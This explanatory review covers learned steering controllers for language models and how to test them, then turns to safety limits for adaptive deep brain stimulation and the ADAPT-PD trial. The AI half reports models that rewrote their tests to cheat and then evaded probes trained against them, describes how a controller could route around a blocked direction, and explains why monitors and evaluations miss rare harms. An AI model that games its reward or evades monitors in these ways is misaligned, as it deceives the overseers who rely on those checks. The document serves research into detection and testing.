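A probe trained on examples of this particular cheating worked much better. It prevented cheating in repeats of the three runs that had supplied its examples, and the scores did not shift. It also suppressed cheating in new runs, but the scores shifted by 0.32, at least as much as with the weaker probe. Training against a readout can therefore make the readout less accurate, even when the training reduces the behaviour.

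Wong and colleagues also found ways to reduce the problem. When they dropped flagged answers from training instead of penalising them, the probe's scores did not shift, although the model still learned cheating that the probe missed. Using easier problems also helped. Without any monitor, 60 percent of runs on the easy problems ended in cheating, compared with all runs on the hard ones, probably because honest work earned more reward on the easy problems.

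The study combined such changes in two other tasks. In a medical chat where the reward favoured agreeing with the patient's own diagnosis, both kinds of monitor reduced wrongful agreement to the level of a model trained without that flaw. In a biography-writing task where the reward favoured detail over truth, a better judge cut the hacking rate by 86 percentage points, but a probe cut it by only 9. No method in the study eliminated reward hacking without some loss of performance.

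### Training around a suppressed direction

Designers might prefer to block a bad direction outright. Wu and Tang tried this during training in *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), again with models that could rewrite their tests. They computed a "shortcut" direction from 60 pairs of sentences about everyday matters, such as closing a customer's ticket without fixing the fault. Although none of the sentences were about programming, the direction separated cheating from other answers with an AUC of 0.97. While the model wrote its training answers, they removed any positive component along this direction from its activations.

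Cheating fell from 99.9 to 72.3 percent in Phi-4-mini and from 78.9 to 53.4 percent in Llama 3.2 3B, but it remained the most common behaviour in both. Wu and Tang explain that the model's weights could still "route around" the blocked direction, which is plausible, but they did not measure this. The direction may instead have represented only part of the behaviour from the start. Similarly, removing a single refusal direction from steering vectors left most of their effect on safety in place.

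Using the same direction as a penalty worked better. For answers whose shortcut score lay above the average of their group, Wu and Tang multiplied the reward by

1 − α σ(z),

where z is the number of standard deviations above that average. With α at 2, cheating fell to 24.9 percent in Phi-4-mini and 15.1 percent in Llama. With α at 1, it was still 84.0 percent in Phi-4-mini. The formula suggests a reason for the difference. An answer one standard deviation above average keeps 27 percent of its reward when α is 1, but when α is 2 the factor is −0.46, which turns a reward of 3.5 into −1.6. The stronger setting therefore punishes every successful answer with an above-average score, where the weaker one only discounts it.

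This result is more encouraging for using readouts in the reward than the one Wong and colleagues got with their first probes. The two studies differ in their models, penalties and length of training, so it is hard to tell which difference explains the results. Wu and Tang also checked that the shortcut direction stayed the same during training, but only in models trained without the penalty, and the penalty is what would push the direction to change.

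A controller may be able to get around a blocked direction by adding allowed directions together. Suppose designers forbid a feature with direction f but allow two others, with directions 0.8f + 0.6g and 0.8f − 0.6g, where g is at right angles to f. Adding both gives 1.6f, a stronger push along f than the forbidden feature would have given by itself. Designers can prevent this by removing the f component from everything the controller adds, though later layers may still rebuild it.

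An adapter such as FSRL, which steers dozens of features at once, could produce this combination at a single token. Cho and colleagues' controller adds one feature at a time, so it would have to spread the two features over successive tokens. It is an open question whether it would learn to do this from reward.

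## How can side effects that ordinary tests miss be found?

If a controller learned to push a model along a forbidden direction by adding two permitted features in turn, its developers might not notice. Each log entry would look harmless, and the model could keep its usual scores on standard benchmarks. To find such a fault, developers need to know why ordinary tests miss it, how many tests it would take to detect it, and which comparisons would expose it.

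### Why harm can stay hidden

A fixed steering vector makes the same change at every token, so a few hundred ordinary prompts give a fair idea of its typical effect. A learned controller chooses which feature to change based on the model's state, so it may work well on those prompts and pick a damaging feature only when, say, a long conversation turns from programming to medicine.

Average scores make harm hard to see when it is concentrated in a few questions. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions, 20 of them about drug doses, and steering reduces correct answers to those 20 from 18 to 8. The overall score falls by one percentage point. If steering also improves the format of ten other answers so that they are now marked correct, the score doesn't fall.

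A test can also have the same flaws as the training reward, as it did when Cho and colleagues used the same refusal detector to train and grade their controller.

The usual way of approving a model is to evaluate one set of weights and then check that nobody has changed them. A steered model also passes this check, because its weights match the approved version exactly, but users get answers from the steered model when only the unsteered one was evaluated.

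Monitors have a similar weakness because developers normally set a probe's threshold using activations that no controller has altered. Once a controller is running, the same score may correspond to a different level of risk.

### How many tests are enough?

Suppose that 0.5 percent of contexts trigger a bad intervention, and that a bad intervention produces a harmful answer 20 percent of the time. The overall failure rate is

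p = 0.005 × 0.2 = 0.001,

or 0.1 percent. The probability that n independent tests all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about 0.37 for 1,000 tests. A developer who runs 1,000 tests therefore has a 37 percent chance of seeing nothing wrong. At a million answers a day, the same controller would produce about 1,000 harmful ones.

A clean result still sets an upper limit on the failure rate. To find it, we ask which rate would give a clean result only 5 percent of the time:

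(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. With no failures in 1,000 tests, we can say with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below about 0.3 percent, which is three times the true rate in this example. It takes 3,000 clean tests to get the limit down to 0.1 percent and three million to get it down to one in a million.

The formula assumes that the tests are independent, but often they aren't. A developer might produce the 1,000 tests by writing 50 prompts and making 20 variations of each. If the fault depends on a prompt's subject, either all 20 variations trigger it or none do, and the chance of missing it rises from 37 to 78 percent. The limit also applies only to the mix of prompts in the test. If real users reach the triggering contexts ten times as often as the tests do, they will see failures ten times as often.

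A developer who knew which contexts trigger the failure would need far fewer tests. The failure rate in those contexts is 20 percent, so 14 tests there are enough for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one failure.

### What SteeringSafety measured

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest study of side effects from steering, using their benchmark *SteeringSafety*, which combines 18 datasets. They steered Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B to remove refusal, reduce hallucination or reduce bias, then measured how the other behaviours in the benchmark changed. The benchmark covers nine areas of behaviour, counting hallucination as two (contradicting a given text and making unsupported claims) and bias as two (giving stereotyped answers and agreeing with toxic statements).

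The comparison covered five methods, all of which compute a direction from contrasting examples. DIM uses the difference between the average activations of the two sets of examples, and removes the component along that direction throughout the model. ACE uses the same direction but edits only one layer, setting the component to its average in the negative examples instead of to zero. The other three methods add a multiple of a direction to the activations. CAA uses the difference between averages on multiple-choice versions of the prompts, and adds it only after the user's instruction. PCA uses the main axis along which the activations vary. LAT uses the main axis of the differences between randomly paired activations, and adds it at several layers.

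For each method, Siu and colleagues searched for the layer and coefficient that worked best on a validation set. They discarded any setting that changed the model's predictions on ordinary instructions by a KL divergence of more than 0.1. If y is a score without steering and y′ the score with it, both between 0 and 1, then

effectiveness = average of (y′ − y) / (1 − y), over the target's datasets
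entanglement = √(average of (y′ − y)²), over all other datasets.

A rise from 0.8 to 0.9 on the target is an effectiveness of 0.5, since it closes half of the gap to a perfect score. For refusal, y is the attack success rate, so a more effective intervention makes the model less safe. Entanglement in the table is in percentage points.

| Behaviour | What the tests measure | Steering to remove refusal | Steering against hallucination | Steering against bias |
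|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Answers to harmful requests | – | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Hallucination | Contradictions and unsupported claims | 3.2 | – | 2.2 |
| Bias | Stereotypes and toxic statements | 2.8 | 2.9 | – |
| Social behaviour | Sycophancy, brand bias, posing as human, prolonging chats | 12.9 | 4.2 | 3.7 |
| Reasoning | Science and other exam questions | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Epistemic integrity | Common misconceptions, distorted paraphrases | 6.6 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
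| Normative judgement | Everyday moral dilemmas | 9.7 | 6.9 | 3.4 |

Reasoning scores hardly moved under any kind of steering, so a developer who relied only on ordinary reasoning tests would have concluded that steering had no side effects. But removing refusal changed social behaviour by 12.9 points, and nearly all of that change was harmful.

These figures are averages. In the worst single case, a score for social behaviour fell by 76 points. Removing refusal lowered moral judgement scores by up to 26 points. Steering against hallucination also shifted political views, which are not in the table, by as much as 28 points to the left or 25 to the right, depending on the model.

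Of 990 measurements of side effects in the three models, 515 showed harm, 343 showed benefit, and 132 showed no change. The harmful effects tended to be larger and made up 84.3 percent of the total squared change. Removing refusal was an exception, because it improved epistemic integrity more than it damaged it.

No method was best everywhere. ACE and DIM were the most effective at removing refusal, closing more than half of the gap except in Gemma. Steering against bias never closed more than 20 percent of the gap. Steering barely reduced unsupported claims in Gemma and Qwen, but CAA and PCA did reduce them in Llama. There, PCA also reduced contradictions of the given text, while CAA increased them. Steering towards a good aim also had side effects. When Siu and colleagues steered Llama towards better moral judgement, its moral judgement improved by up to 21.2 points, but with ACE and CAA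 it also became more biased and made more unsupported claims. A developer therefore can't assume that test results from one model or method hold for another.

### Does conditional steering reduce side effects?

Siu and colleagues also tested conditional steering, which uses a gate to apply the intervention only on matching prompts. Steering with neither the gate nor the KL limit often produced more than twice as much entanglement as steering with the KL limit. When they removed refusal, the gate reduced entanglement to nearly the level seen with the KL limit, without reducing effectiveness. When they steered against hallucination, gated steering was usually the most effective version and added only minor side effects.

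The gate worked poorly for bias because the test prompts resembled the ordinary instructions used to calibrate it, so it opened when it should have stayed closed. It also failed to protect Llama during steering against contradictions, and the model still became partly jailbroken, much more biased and worse at moral judgement. Siu and colleagues did not test the gate together with the KL limit, though the combination might have worked better than either alone.

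Adding a gate can lower measured entanglement without reducing the damage the intervention does when the gate opens. If the gate stays closed on a test prompt, the model answers as it would without steering, and the test records no side effect. The improvement may therefore mainly reflect how well the gate tells target prompts from others. A learned controller that rarely acts could score well on a broad benchmark for the same reason, even if it does serious harm in the few states where it acts.

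The benchmark has other limits that matter for controllers. All the directions were fixed before the test began. Answers were at most 64 tokens long, so harm that builds up over a long answer could not appear. Each social behaviour had about 110 test prompts, which is enough to detect a fall of 76 points, but a failure that occurs 0.1 percent of the time would go unseen in about 90 percent of such tests. The language model that judged those behaviours agreed only moderately with people, and Siu and colleagues advise reading its results as trends.

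In a separate test with prompts of up to 32,000 tokens, steering changed scores by at most 6.1 points. This is weak evidence that steering is safe in long contexts, because Llama answered only 26.1 percent of the questions correctly without steering. Guessing among four options would give about the same score, so steering could hardly have lowered it.

### Testing the whole system with independent graders

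Testing a learned controller has to start with the system that users will get, including the controller, its limits, any gate and the exact version of the model. Developers should repeat every safety test that the unsteered model passed, because those results no longer apply. The repeated tests will reveal common side effects of the kinds they cover, but they can't detect kinds of harm that nobody thought to measure, and they easily miss rare side effects, as the arithmetic above shows.

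A controller should be tested with graders that weren't used to train it. A new grader can expose answers that exploit a weakness in the old one, but only if it doesn't share that weakness. Wong and colleagues found that tricks learned against one language-model judge also fooled other judges, so a second judge of the same type is a poor safeguard. It is better to combine different kinds of evidence, such as running a program, checking a fact against a source and having people read a random sample of answers.

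Graders should also record answers that they can't score. When Siu and colleagues asked Llama to choose between political opinions, two thirds of its answers under standard steering were not valid choices, so they compared the probabilities that the model gave to the two options. This is a reasonable way to measure a leaning, but a user would seldom have seen that leaning in an answer.

### Changing the dose

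Developers measure dose and response by multiplying the controller's changes by a factor that runs from 0 to somewhat above 1, and recording the target behaviour and the side effects at each step. Cao and colleagues found that harm can peak at an intermediate dose, so the steps need to be small. The resulting curve shows whether a lower dose would keep most of the benefit, and how far the normal setting is from a dangerous one.

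If a learned controller's push is weakened, the activations at the next token change, and the controller may then choose a different feature. A curve of side effects against strength therefore mixes the effect of strength with the effect of new choices. To separate them, developers can record the controller's choices at normal strength and replay them at other strengths. Neither the original test nor the replay will find a fault that depends on an unusual context missing from the test prompts.

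### Replaying the same input

Some harmful answers would have occurred even without the controller. To find out which ones it caused, developers can run each input with the controller on, with it off, and with random interventions. The random interventions should act at the same tokens and with the same strength as the controller, but use features chosen at random from those the controller is allowed to use. The table shows how to interpret some possible results.

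| Harmful answers, controller off | Harmful answers, random interventions | Harmful answers, controller on | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 3% | Any disturbance of this size does the damage |
| 1% | 1% | 3% | The controller's choice of features does the damage |
| 1% | 3% | 1% | The controller has learned to avoid harmful features |
| 1% | 1% | 1% | No overall effect on these inputs |

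Using the same inputs for both versions also greatly reduces the number of tests needed. Suppose the model gives harmful answers to 1 percent of prompts without the controller and 1.1 percent with it. If developers test the two versions on separate random samples, they need about 160,000 prompts per version for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. If they use the same prompts and the same random draws for choosing words, the controller must have caused any change from a safe answer to a harmful one. About 3,000 prompts then give a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one such change.

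A single answer that changes from safe to harmful doesn't prove a systematic fault, because altering one word can make a borderline answer safe or harmful. Developers should also count the answers that changed from harmful to safe, and check how often random interventions produce each kind of change. Otherwise, if the overall rate of harmful answers stays at 1 percent, they could miss that the controller prevents ten harmful answers and causes ten others.

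Once the steered and unsteered models write different words, those words also make their later activations differ. To isolate the direct effect of the activation changes, testers can give both models the same finished text and compare the probabilities they assign to each token. This also shows at which token the effect begins, but it misses harm that develops only through the words the steered model would have written.

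### Removing groups of interventions

Once developers know about a side effect, they can look for its source by blocking some of the interventions, as Ferrao and colleagues did when they switched off all changes to style features. They can search 16,000 features without testing each one separately by blocking half of them, checking whether the harm disappears, and repeating the process on the half that contains the source. If a single feature is responsible, 14 rounds are enough to find it, since 2¹⁴ is 16,384.

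The search becomes unreliable if several features are involved. If either of two features can cause the harm alone, blocking just one won't prevent it. If the harm requires both, blocking either one removes it and makes the other look safe. The roughly 128 million possible pairs are too many to test in full. Developers also have to decide what happens when the controller selects a blocked feature. If it uses its next choice instead, the test measures the effect of the replacement as well as the effect of the removal. Skipping the intervention avoids this but changes how often the controller acts.

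### Long conversations and withdrawal

If a controller causes a failure in 0.1 percent of answers, the chance of at least one failure in a conversation of 100 answers is about 10 percent, even if its effects don't build up. But they may well build up, because the model reads its own steered text at each turn. Long test conversations should include changes of subject, corrections by the user and returns to earlier questions. Developers can plot the readout, the strength of the interventions and independent grades against the turn number to look for drift. Because these conversations are expensive to run and grade, there will be few of them, so they are better at revealing gradual decline than rare failures.

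Testers should also switch the controller off partway through. The text it influenced stays in the conversation. So do altered activations, because a transformer stores intermediate results for earlier tokens and its attention layers keep using them. Testers can separate the two by withdrawing the controller in two ways:

- They keep the stored results and let the model continue without the controller.
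- They delete the stored results and have the unsteered model read the whole conversation again before it continues.

If only the stored results cause a problem, it will appear in the first case but not the second. If it appears in both, the text written under steering is more likely the cause. Developers can compare the model's behaviour with a conversation that was never steered to see whether it returns to normal, and after how many turns. This tests only the withdrawals that developers try, at the moments they choose. A failure in the middle of a task with real consequences may be harder to recover from.

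### Adversarial prompts

Random test prompts seldom resemble an attacker's. Developers should therefore rerun known jailbreaks on the steered system, including those that fail on the unsteered model, since even steering towards a text format can make jailbreaks more successful. They should also attack the controller itself by searching for inputs that push its readout to an extreme or make it choose features it rarely uses. An automated search can find these inputs quickly because it can check the controller's output directly instead of waiting for a harmful answer.

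A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but the success rate is a poor guide to how often ordinary users would encounter it. A failed search provides even less information. The limit of 3/n doesn't apply because the prompts are not a random sample, and a better attacker might succeed immediately.

None of the studies of learned controllers described so far ran this whole programme. Parts of it are clearly practical, since Cho and colleagues compared their controller with random features, and Ferrao and colleagues removed groups of features. We don't know how many hidden faults the full programme would find.

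### What a log of interventions can add

A useful log records the readout, the chosen feature, the coefficient and the surrounding text at every token. It helps testers mainly by showing them where to look. Suppose testers flag the 5 percent of contexts with unusual entries, such as a rare feature or a sudden run of strong interventions, and these contexts contain 80 percent of the bad interventions in the earlier example. Bad interventions then occur in 8 percent of flagged contexts instead of 0.5 percent, and failures occur in 1.6 percent. Fewer than 200 tests on flagged contexts give a 95 percent chance of finding a failure, compared with 3,000 on ordinary ones.

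This works only if bad interventions look unusual. If the controller does harm with a feature it uses all the time, the log will contain the evidence, but it won't stand out. People who read the feature's label may also miss the danger, since labels have been poor guides to what steering does.

### Can a monitor read altered activations?

Nobody in this literature seems to have measured how well activation monitors work while a learned controller is acting on the same model. The nearest evidence concerns changes to weights. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear probes on two open models to detect harmful requests, personal information, high-stakes situations and requests that call for refusal, then kept the probes fixed while changing the models. Between 1 and 3 percent of the probes lost at least 0.05 of their AUC after quantization, which stores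 a model's weights less precisely, compared with 43 to 54 percent after fine-tuning. Probes for personal information degraded most and those for refusal least.

The AUC understates the practical loss. For the probes that detected harmful requests, AUC fell by a median of only 0.024, but the share of harmful requests they caught at a 1 percent false alarm rate fell by a median of 10 percentage points. The second figure would matter much more to an operator who can tolerate few false alarms.

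New probes trained on the updated models recovered most of the lost performance, so the information was usually still in the activations but encoded differently. Duan also repaired the old probes without new labels by realigning the new activations with the old ones, which worked in all 111 cases that needed repair. The same repair may be harder with a controller, because fine-tuning changes the model once, while a controller can make a different change at every token. Running the probe before the intervention, or subtracting the logged change from its input, helps only at the layer and token where the controller intervenes. Developers should therefore measure the monitor's error rates with the controller running, separately for tokens where it acts and tokens where it doesn't.

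Even a direction that reliably detects a concept is a poor check on a controller that pushes along it. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) tested on 11 tasks whether steering directions can also be used for monitoring. It found that its own directions detected the corresponding concepts reliably, while those learned by a fine-tuning method called ReFT did not.

Asking the model whether its activations have been altered is a poor alternative. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) found no evidence that models' answers track changes to their hidden states. When the model could choose between altered text, altered activations and no change, it could not reliably tell the first two apart. Training may help, since *Steering Awareness* (2025) reports that small models can learn to detect steering, although earlier tests on production Claude models found low reliability. Such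 detection would still show only that steering had occurred, which the log already records, and not whether it caused harm.

### Translating activations into text

A newer kind of monitor describes activations in words. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents one built from two copies of the language model. One copy turns an activation into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Reinforcement learning trains both to make the rebuilt activation match the original as closely as possible. Anthropic used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases in which the model's activations represented that it was being tested, but this didn't appear in its output. Other methods supported these findings.

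Such a tool could, in principle, reveal a side effect that no one had thought to build a probe for. But its training directly rewards only accurate rebuilding, not true descriptions. A controller also produces activations unlike those in the tool's training data, and the tool may still describe them fluently. A large rebuilding error would be a useful warning sign, but the description could be wrong even if the error were small.

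As of December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team gives priority to monitoring for misaligned behaviour that a model doesn't put into words. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that it has become more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly, because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people can learn less from reading it. The UK's AI Security Institute, in its *Technical primer* (2026), describes many monitoring techniques as new and their limits as poorly understood.

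Developers can partly estimate how often their own monitor misses faults by planting some. They could insert 100 interventions known to cause harm into otherwise normal runs, without telling the people who operate the monitor. If the monitor catches 80, it probably catches roughly 80 percent of similar faults. Developers can test the whole programme in the same way, by deliberately training a controller on a flawed reward. In a similar test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had automated investigators examine a model that had been made misaligned on purpose, and investigators with access to the written descriptions did better than those without. The detection rate may be lower for faults that a controller discovers through training, because people can only plant faults they are able to imagine.

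## How are patients with closed-loop stimulators protected?

An adaptive stimulator relies on several layers of protection, since doctors can't plant faults in a patient's device to see whether a monitor catches them, as developers can with a model's controller. One limit keeps the electrical charge below the level that injures brain tissue, and a much narrower one, set for each patient, restricts the current the controller may choose. If the controller works badly, the device can return to fixed stimulation. Clinical trials and regulators check whether these protections are good enough.

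### How much charge the tissue can take

A stimulator delivers its current in short pulses. The charge per phase, Q, is the current multiplied by the time for which it flows in one direction. The charge density, D, is Q divided by the surface area of the electrode contact. The usual safety rule, the Shannon equation, combines the two:

log D = k − log Q,

where Q is in microcoulombs (µC), D is in µC per square centimetre, and the logarithms are to base 10. The constant k marks the boundary between safe and harmful stimulation. *Non-clinical and Pre-clinical Testing to Demonstrate Safety of the Barostim Neo Electrode* places it between 1.5 and 2.0, and *Stimulus waveform design for decreasing charge and increasing stimulation selectivity* treats values below 1.85 as safe.

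The rule is easier to use in another form. It requires the product of Q and D to stay below 10ᵏ, and since D is Q/A for a contact of area A, the largest permitted charge is

Q_max = √(A · 10ᵏ).

A contact four times as large therefore allows only twice the charge.

Lee, Han and Kwon (2025), in *Technological Advances and Medical Applications of Implantable Electronic Devices*, give a diameter of 1.27 millimetres for Medtronic's DBS electrode. Assume that each contact is a cylinder 1.5 millimetres high, which gives it an area of about 0.060 square centimetres. With a current of 3 milliamps and a phase of 69 microseconds, both typical of adaptive stimulation,

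Q = 3 mA × 69 µs ≈ 0.21 µC
D = 0.21 / 0.060 ≈ 3.5 µC/cm²
log(QD) ≈ −0.14.

This is far below even the strictest boundary of 1.5. At that boundary, the contact could deliver about 1.4 µC per phase, which would require 20 milliamps.

The margin depends on the length of the pulse as well as the current. Lee and colleagues list pulse widths from 60 to 450 microseconds for this electrode. At 450 microseconds, the same 3 milliamps deliver 1.35 µC, which is almost at the boundary, so limiting the current alone does not limit the charge. *Safety of long-term electrical peripheral nerve stimulation* prints the equation with nanocoulombs instead of microcoulombs but gives the same range for k. Used that way, the equation would give a permitted charge a thousand times too small, which would rule out ordinary DBS.

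Shannon's rule came from a narrow set of experiments that used flat platinum discs on the surface of the brain. Later work has criticised it as too strict in some cases and too lax in others. For a disc 1 millimetre across, the rule gives a limit of about 90 µC/cm². The Barostim study tested iridium oxide-coated electrodes designed to stimulate pressure sensors in the neck artery, and found no tissue damage at charge densities of up to 255 µC/cm².

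Shannon's formula looks too permissive for very small electrodes. *Amplitude- and frequency-dependent activation of layer II/III neurons by intracortical microstimulation* cites a suggested limit of 4 nanocoulombs per phase for contacts smaller than 2,000 square micrometres. For the study's own 703-square-micrometre electrode, Shannon's formula would allow 15 nanocoulombs even with k at 1.5. At 16 nanocoulombs and above, a few cells stayed active after the stimulation stopped, a possible sign of overstimulation. But restoring sensation or movement seems to take between 3 and 10 nanocoulombs, so the stricter limit could rule out some useful stimulation.

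The rule also describes only a single pulse. According to *Spatial Transcriptomics as a Novel Approach to Redefine Electrical Stimulation Safety*, the number of pulses per second and the share of time spent stimulating also affect safety, and cells can be stressed without damage visible under a microscope. *A universal model of electrochemical safety limits in vivo for electrophysiological stimulation* adds that the equation leaves out the electrode's shape and material. *NeurostimML* proposes a machine-learning model to predict damage from a larger set of stimulation parameters. Standard DBS doesn't look dangerous in light of these limitations, because its usual settings are far below the boundary, but a new electrode or an unusual pattern of pulses needs its own tests.

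### Why harmless currents can still change behaviour

The Shannon equation predicts whether stimulation will injure cells. It doesn't cover side effects such as slurred speech or elation, which mostly arise in healthy cells. The contact in the example could deliver more than six times as much current as it does now before reaching the strictest tissue limit, but many patients would have intolerable side effects long before that.

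No single number could serve as a behavioural limit for every patient, because the same stimulation can help one person and harm another. Fleeting and colleagues summarise an analysis of 61 patients with Parkinson's disease and 46 with Alzheimer's disease, whose electrodes stimulated sites that varied in how strongly they were connected to a memory circuit. A stronger connection was associated with cognitive decline in patients under 65 and with improvement in those over 65, whichever disease they had. This is a correlation across patients, so something else that changes with age could explain it. Still, a limit that suits the average patient could be wrong for both age groups.

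### Limits set for each patient

Clinicians find the safe range of current by testing each patient. According to the FDA's review of Medtronic's adaptive mode, *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data (SSED)* (2025), the clinician must set a lower and an upper current before the mode can run. The software accepts values up to 25.5 milliamps, but clinicians in the ADAPT-PD trial chose far lower ones. The table shows typical settings for the single-threshold and dual-threshold modes.

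| Setting in ADAPT-PD | Single threshold | Dual threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Lower limit, average | 2.1 mA | 2.1 mA |
| Upper limit, average | 2.8 mA | 3.0 mA |
| Time to ramp up, median | 0.25 seconds | 2.5 minutes |
| Time to ramp down, median | 0.25 seconds | 5 minutes |
| Detection blank, median | 0.55 seconds | 2 seconds |

On average, the controller could move the current by less than 1 milliamp. This narrow range may be the most important protection, because it applies regardless of the readout. If an artefact makes beta look high all day, the patient gets 3 milliamps all day, which a clinician has already judged safe for that person. The lower limit matters just as much, because it prevents a false low reading from stopping the treatment.

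Ramps keep the current from jumping. In dual-threshold mode the device typically takes twice as long to lower the current as to raise it, so the patient loses little treatment when beta drops briefly. But a patient who is getting too much current also waits longer for relief.

Two other safeguards work on the signal. Smoothing averages recent readings so that one odd value has less effect, and the detection blank provides a refractory period, which makes the device wait before it reacts again. Koeglsperger and colleagues judge that these measures, together with the current limits, don't deal adequately with artefacts from movement or outside interference. If nine normal readings have a value of 1 and one artefact has a value of 10, the average is only 1.9, but if the artefact lasts for all ten readings, smoothing doesn't reduce it at all. Busch and colleagues found when programming their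 patients' stimulators that walking can easily produce artefacts that long. Better filters exist, but they need extra hardware or computing power, and both are scarce in an implant.

Another device can also cause interference. Some patients have two stimulators, one for each side of the brain. The FDA warns that one could pick up the other's pulses and adjust its current to those instead of to the patient's brain activity. ADAPT-PD excluded such patients, and under the labelling, clinicians should not use the adaptive mode in anyone with more than one implanted stimulator.

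### Returning to fixed stimulation

Patients can pause the adaptive mode with a handheld programmer, and the device then continues at a fixed current that the clinician chose in advance. Switching the stimulator off instead would bring the symptoms back. The fallback works well partly because patients already know the treatment. Everyone in ADAPT-PD had been stable on continuous stimulation before the trial began.

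This protection was used during the trial. Staff recorded temporary pauses at 48 visits, involving 25 participants, in the set-up phase, and at ten visits, involving seven participants, in the evaluation phase.

A pause button protects only patients who notice a problem and can press it. The FDA therefore advises against implanting the system in patients who can't operate the programmer and have nobody to do it for them. Some side effects also make patients less willing to stop the stimulation, as with the people with obsessive-compulsive disorder who enjoyed their periods of unusual elation. An upper limit that they can't change protects these patients better than a button does.

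A limit on current doesn't prevent a device from stimulating too often, so some designs add a daily cap. Katherine Scangos and colleagues at the University of California, San Francisco, used one in a single patient with severe depression, whom they described in *Nature Medicine* in 2021. Her implant detected a pattern of amygdala activity that accompanied her symptoms and responded with six seconds of stimulation at another site. The team allowed at most 300 bursts a day, or 30 minutes in total. If a faulty readout had triggered a burst every minute, the device would have reached its cap after five hours and delivered nothing for the rest of the day. Such a cap limits overtreatment, but the patient may then go without treatment when she needs it, so it would be a poor choice for a disease such as Parkinson's, in which symptoms return soon after stimulation stops.

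### The ADAPT-PD trial

ADAPT-PD is the largest test of these protections working together. The trial ran at ten centres in the United States, Canada, the Netherlands and France. Its published report, *Long-Term Personalized Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson Disease* (2025), covers the 68 participants in the primary cohort. A second cohort of 17 had electrodes that directed the current to one side, and the FDA's safety analysis includes all 85 participants.

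Participants first spent about a month on their usual continuous stimulation. Clinicians then had up to two months to set up and adjust both adaptive modes. Participants who found both modes acceptable used each for 30 days, in random order and without knowing which was which. Those who found only one acceptable used that one. Afterwards, participants could continue with their preferred mode for about ten months, and then in an extended phase until the device was on the market.

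Of the 68 participants in the primary cohort, 53 completed the month on continuous stimulation and 45 reached the evaluation. Of those 45, ten tried only the dual-threshold mode, five tried only the single-threshold mode and 30 tried both. Across both cohorts, 12 of the 85 people failed the first screening for a usable brain signal, six of them because of artefacts.

The main measure was "on" time without troublesome dyskinesia, the hours when medication and stimulation control the symptoms and involuntary movement is not a burden. Participants recorded it in a diary every half hour for at least three days. Under the original plan, a participant counted as a success if this time fell by no more than one standard deviation compared with continuous stimulation. The trial would succeed if at least half of the participants met that criterion.

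This test was lenient. The standard deviation was at least three hours, so a patient who lost nearly three good hours a day would still have counted as a success. The FDA also found a statistical flaw. The threshold for success was calculated from the same data it was applied to, which could make success too easy to reach when the results were skewed, as they were for the single-threshold mode. The criterion was later tightened to a loss of no more than two hours, but because this change came after the trial, the FDA treated the results as descriptive and not as a formal test.

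| Share of participants who met the criterion | Single threshold | Dual threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Original criterion | 92% | 95% |
| Revised criterion | 79% | 91% |
| Revised criterion, including those who found the mode unacceptable during set-up | 64% | 79% |

The figures in the first row come from Bronte-Stewart's *Chronic Adaptive DBS Provides Similar "On" Time with Trend of Improvement*, and the others come from the FDA. The last row is the most useful for a patient deciding whether to try adaptive stimulation, since nobody knows beforehand whether the patient will tolerate it. In that row, the lower confidence limit for the single-threshold mode is 46 percent, so the trial can't rule out that fewer than half of such patients would do about as well as before.

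Average results were better than these criteria required. With dual-threshold stimulation, good "on" time rose from 12.3 to 13.6 hours a day, and "off" time, when symptoms return, fell from 2.8 to 1.3 hours. The FDA regards a change of one hour as clinically significant. With a single threshold, the gain was only 0.6 hours. Quality of life did not change measurably in either mode.

The saving in stimulation energy was also small. It averaged 13 to 15 percent, compared with 55 percent in the earlier small studies. Single-threshold stimulation even shortened typical battery life by 4 percent a year, partly because the device has to sample the brain signal more often.

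It is uncertain how much of the benefit came from the adaptive mode itself. Participants all received continuous stimulation first and knew when they had moved to adaptive stimulation, so expectation, two months of extra attention to their settings or the passage of time could have contributed to the improvement. The FDA concluded that the trial could not establish whether adaptive stimulation is more effective than continuous, but approved it as an option for carefully selected patients.

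### Patients who preferred the mode with less "on" time

The averages hid large differences between patients. According to Koeglsperger and colleagues, the single-threshold mode gave 13 participants more good "on" time than continuous stimulation did and gave 16 participants less. Dual-threshold stimulation gave 22 participants more and 13 less. About 45 percent of patients preferred adaptive stimulation even though their diaries recorded less good "on" time with it.

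The reviewers suggest that patients may have valued things the diary doesn't capture, such as more predictable days, fewer side effects at certain hours or a greater sense of control. But the patients knew they were receiving the new treatment, which may have biased their judgement. Some of the recorded losses may also be due to chance, because a diary kept for a few days is an imprecise measure. The trial can't separate these explanations, so it doesn't settle whether a controller should maximise diary hours or follow patients' preferences. Maximising diary hours would take away something patients wanted if their judgement was right, but following their preferences would make their symptoms worse if expectation had misled them.

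The share of patients who preferred adaptive stimulation depends on how preference was measured. *BrainSense™ and Adaptive DBS (aDBS)*, Medtronic's brochure about the trial, reports 98 percent after 30 days. That figure is the share of participants who chose to stay on an adaptive mode (44 of 45), after the trial had excluded those who tolerated neither adaptive mode. In the trial's questionnaire, 67 percent preferred the single-threshold mode to continuous stimulation, and 70 percent preferred the dual-threshold mode.

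Accounts of the long-term phase also differ in their numbers. Koeglsperger and colleagues give 40 participants in one sentence, but elsewhere say that 45 entered the phase and 44 continued. The FDA's flow chart explains the difference for the primary cohort: 45 people completed the evaluation, 44 went on to long-term follow-up, and 40 continued into the extended phase. Koeglsperger and colleagues also write that 17 of 27 participants preferred dual threshold. Bronte-Stewart reports that 17 chose single threshold and 27 chose dual, which adds up to the 44 in long-term follow-up.

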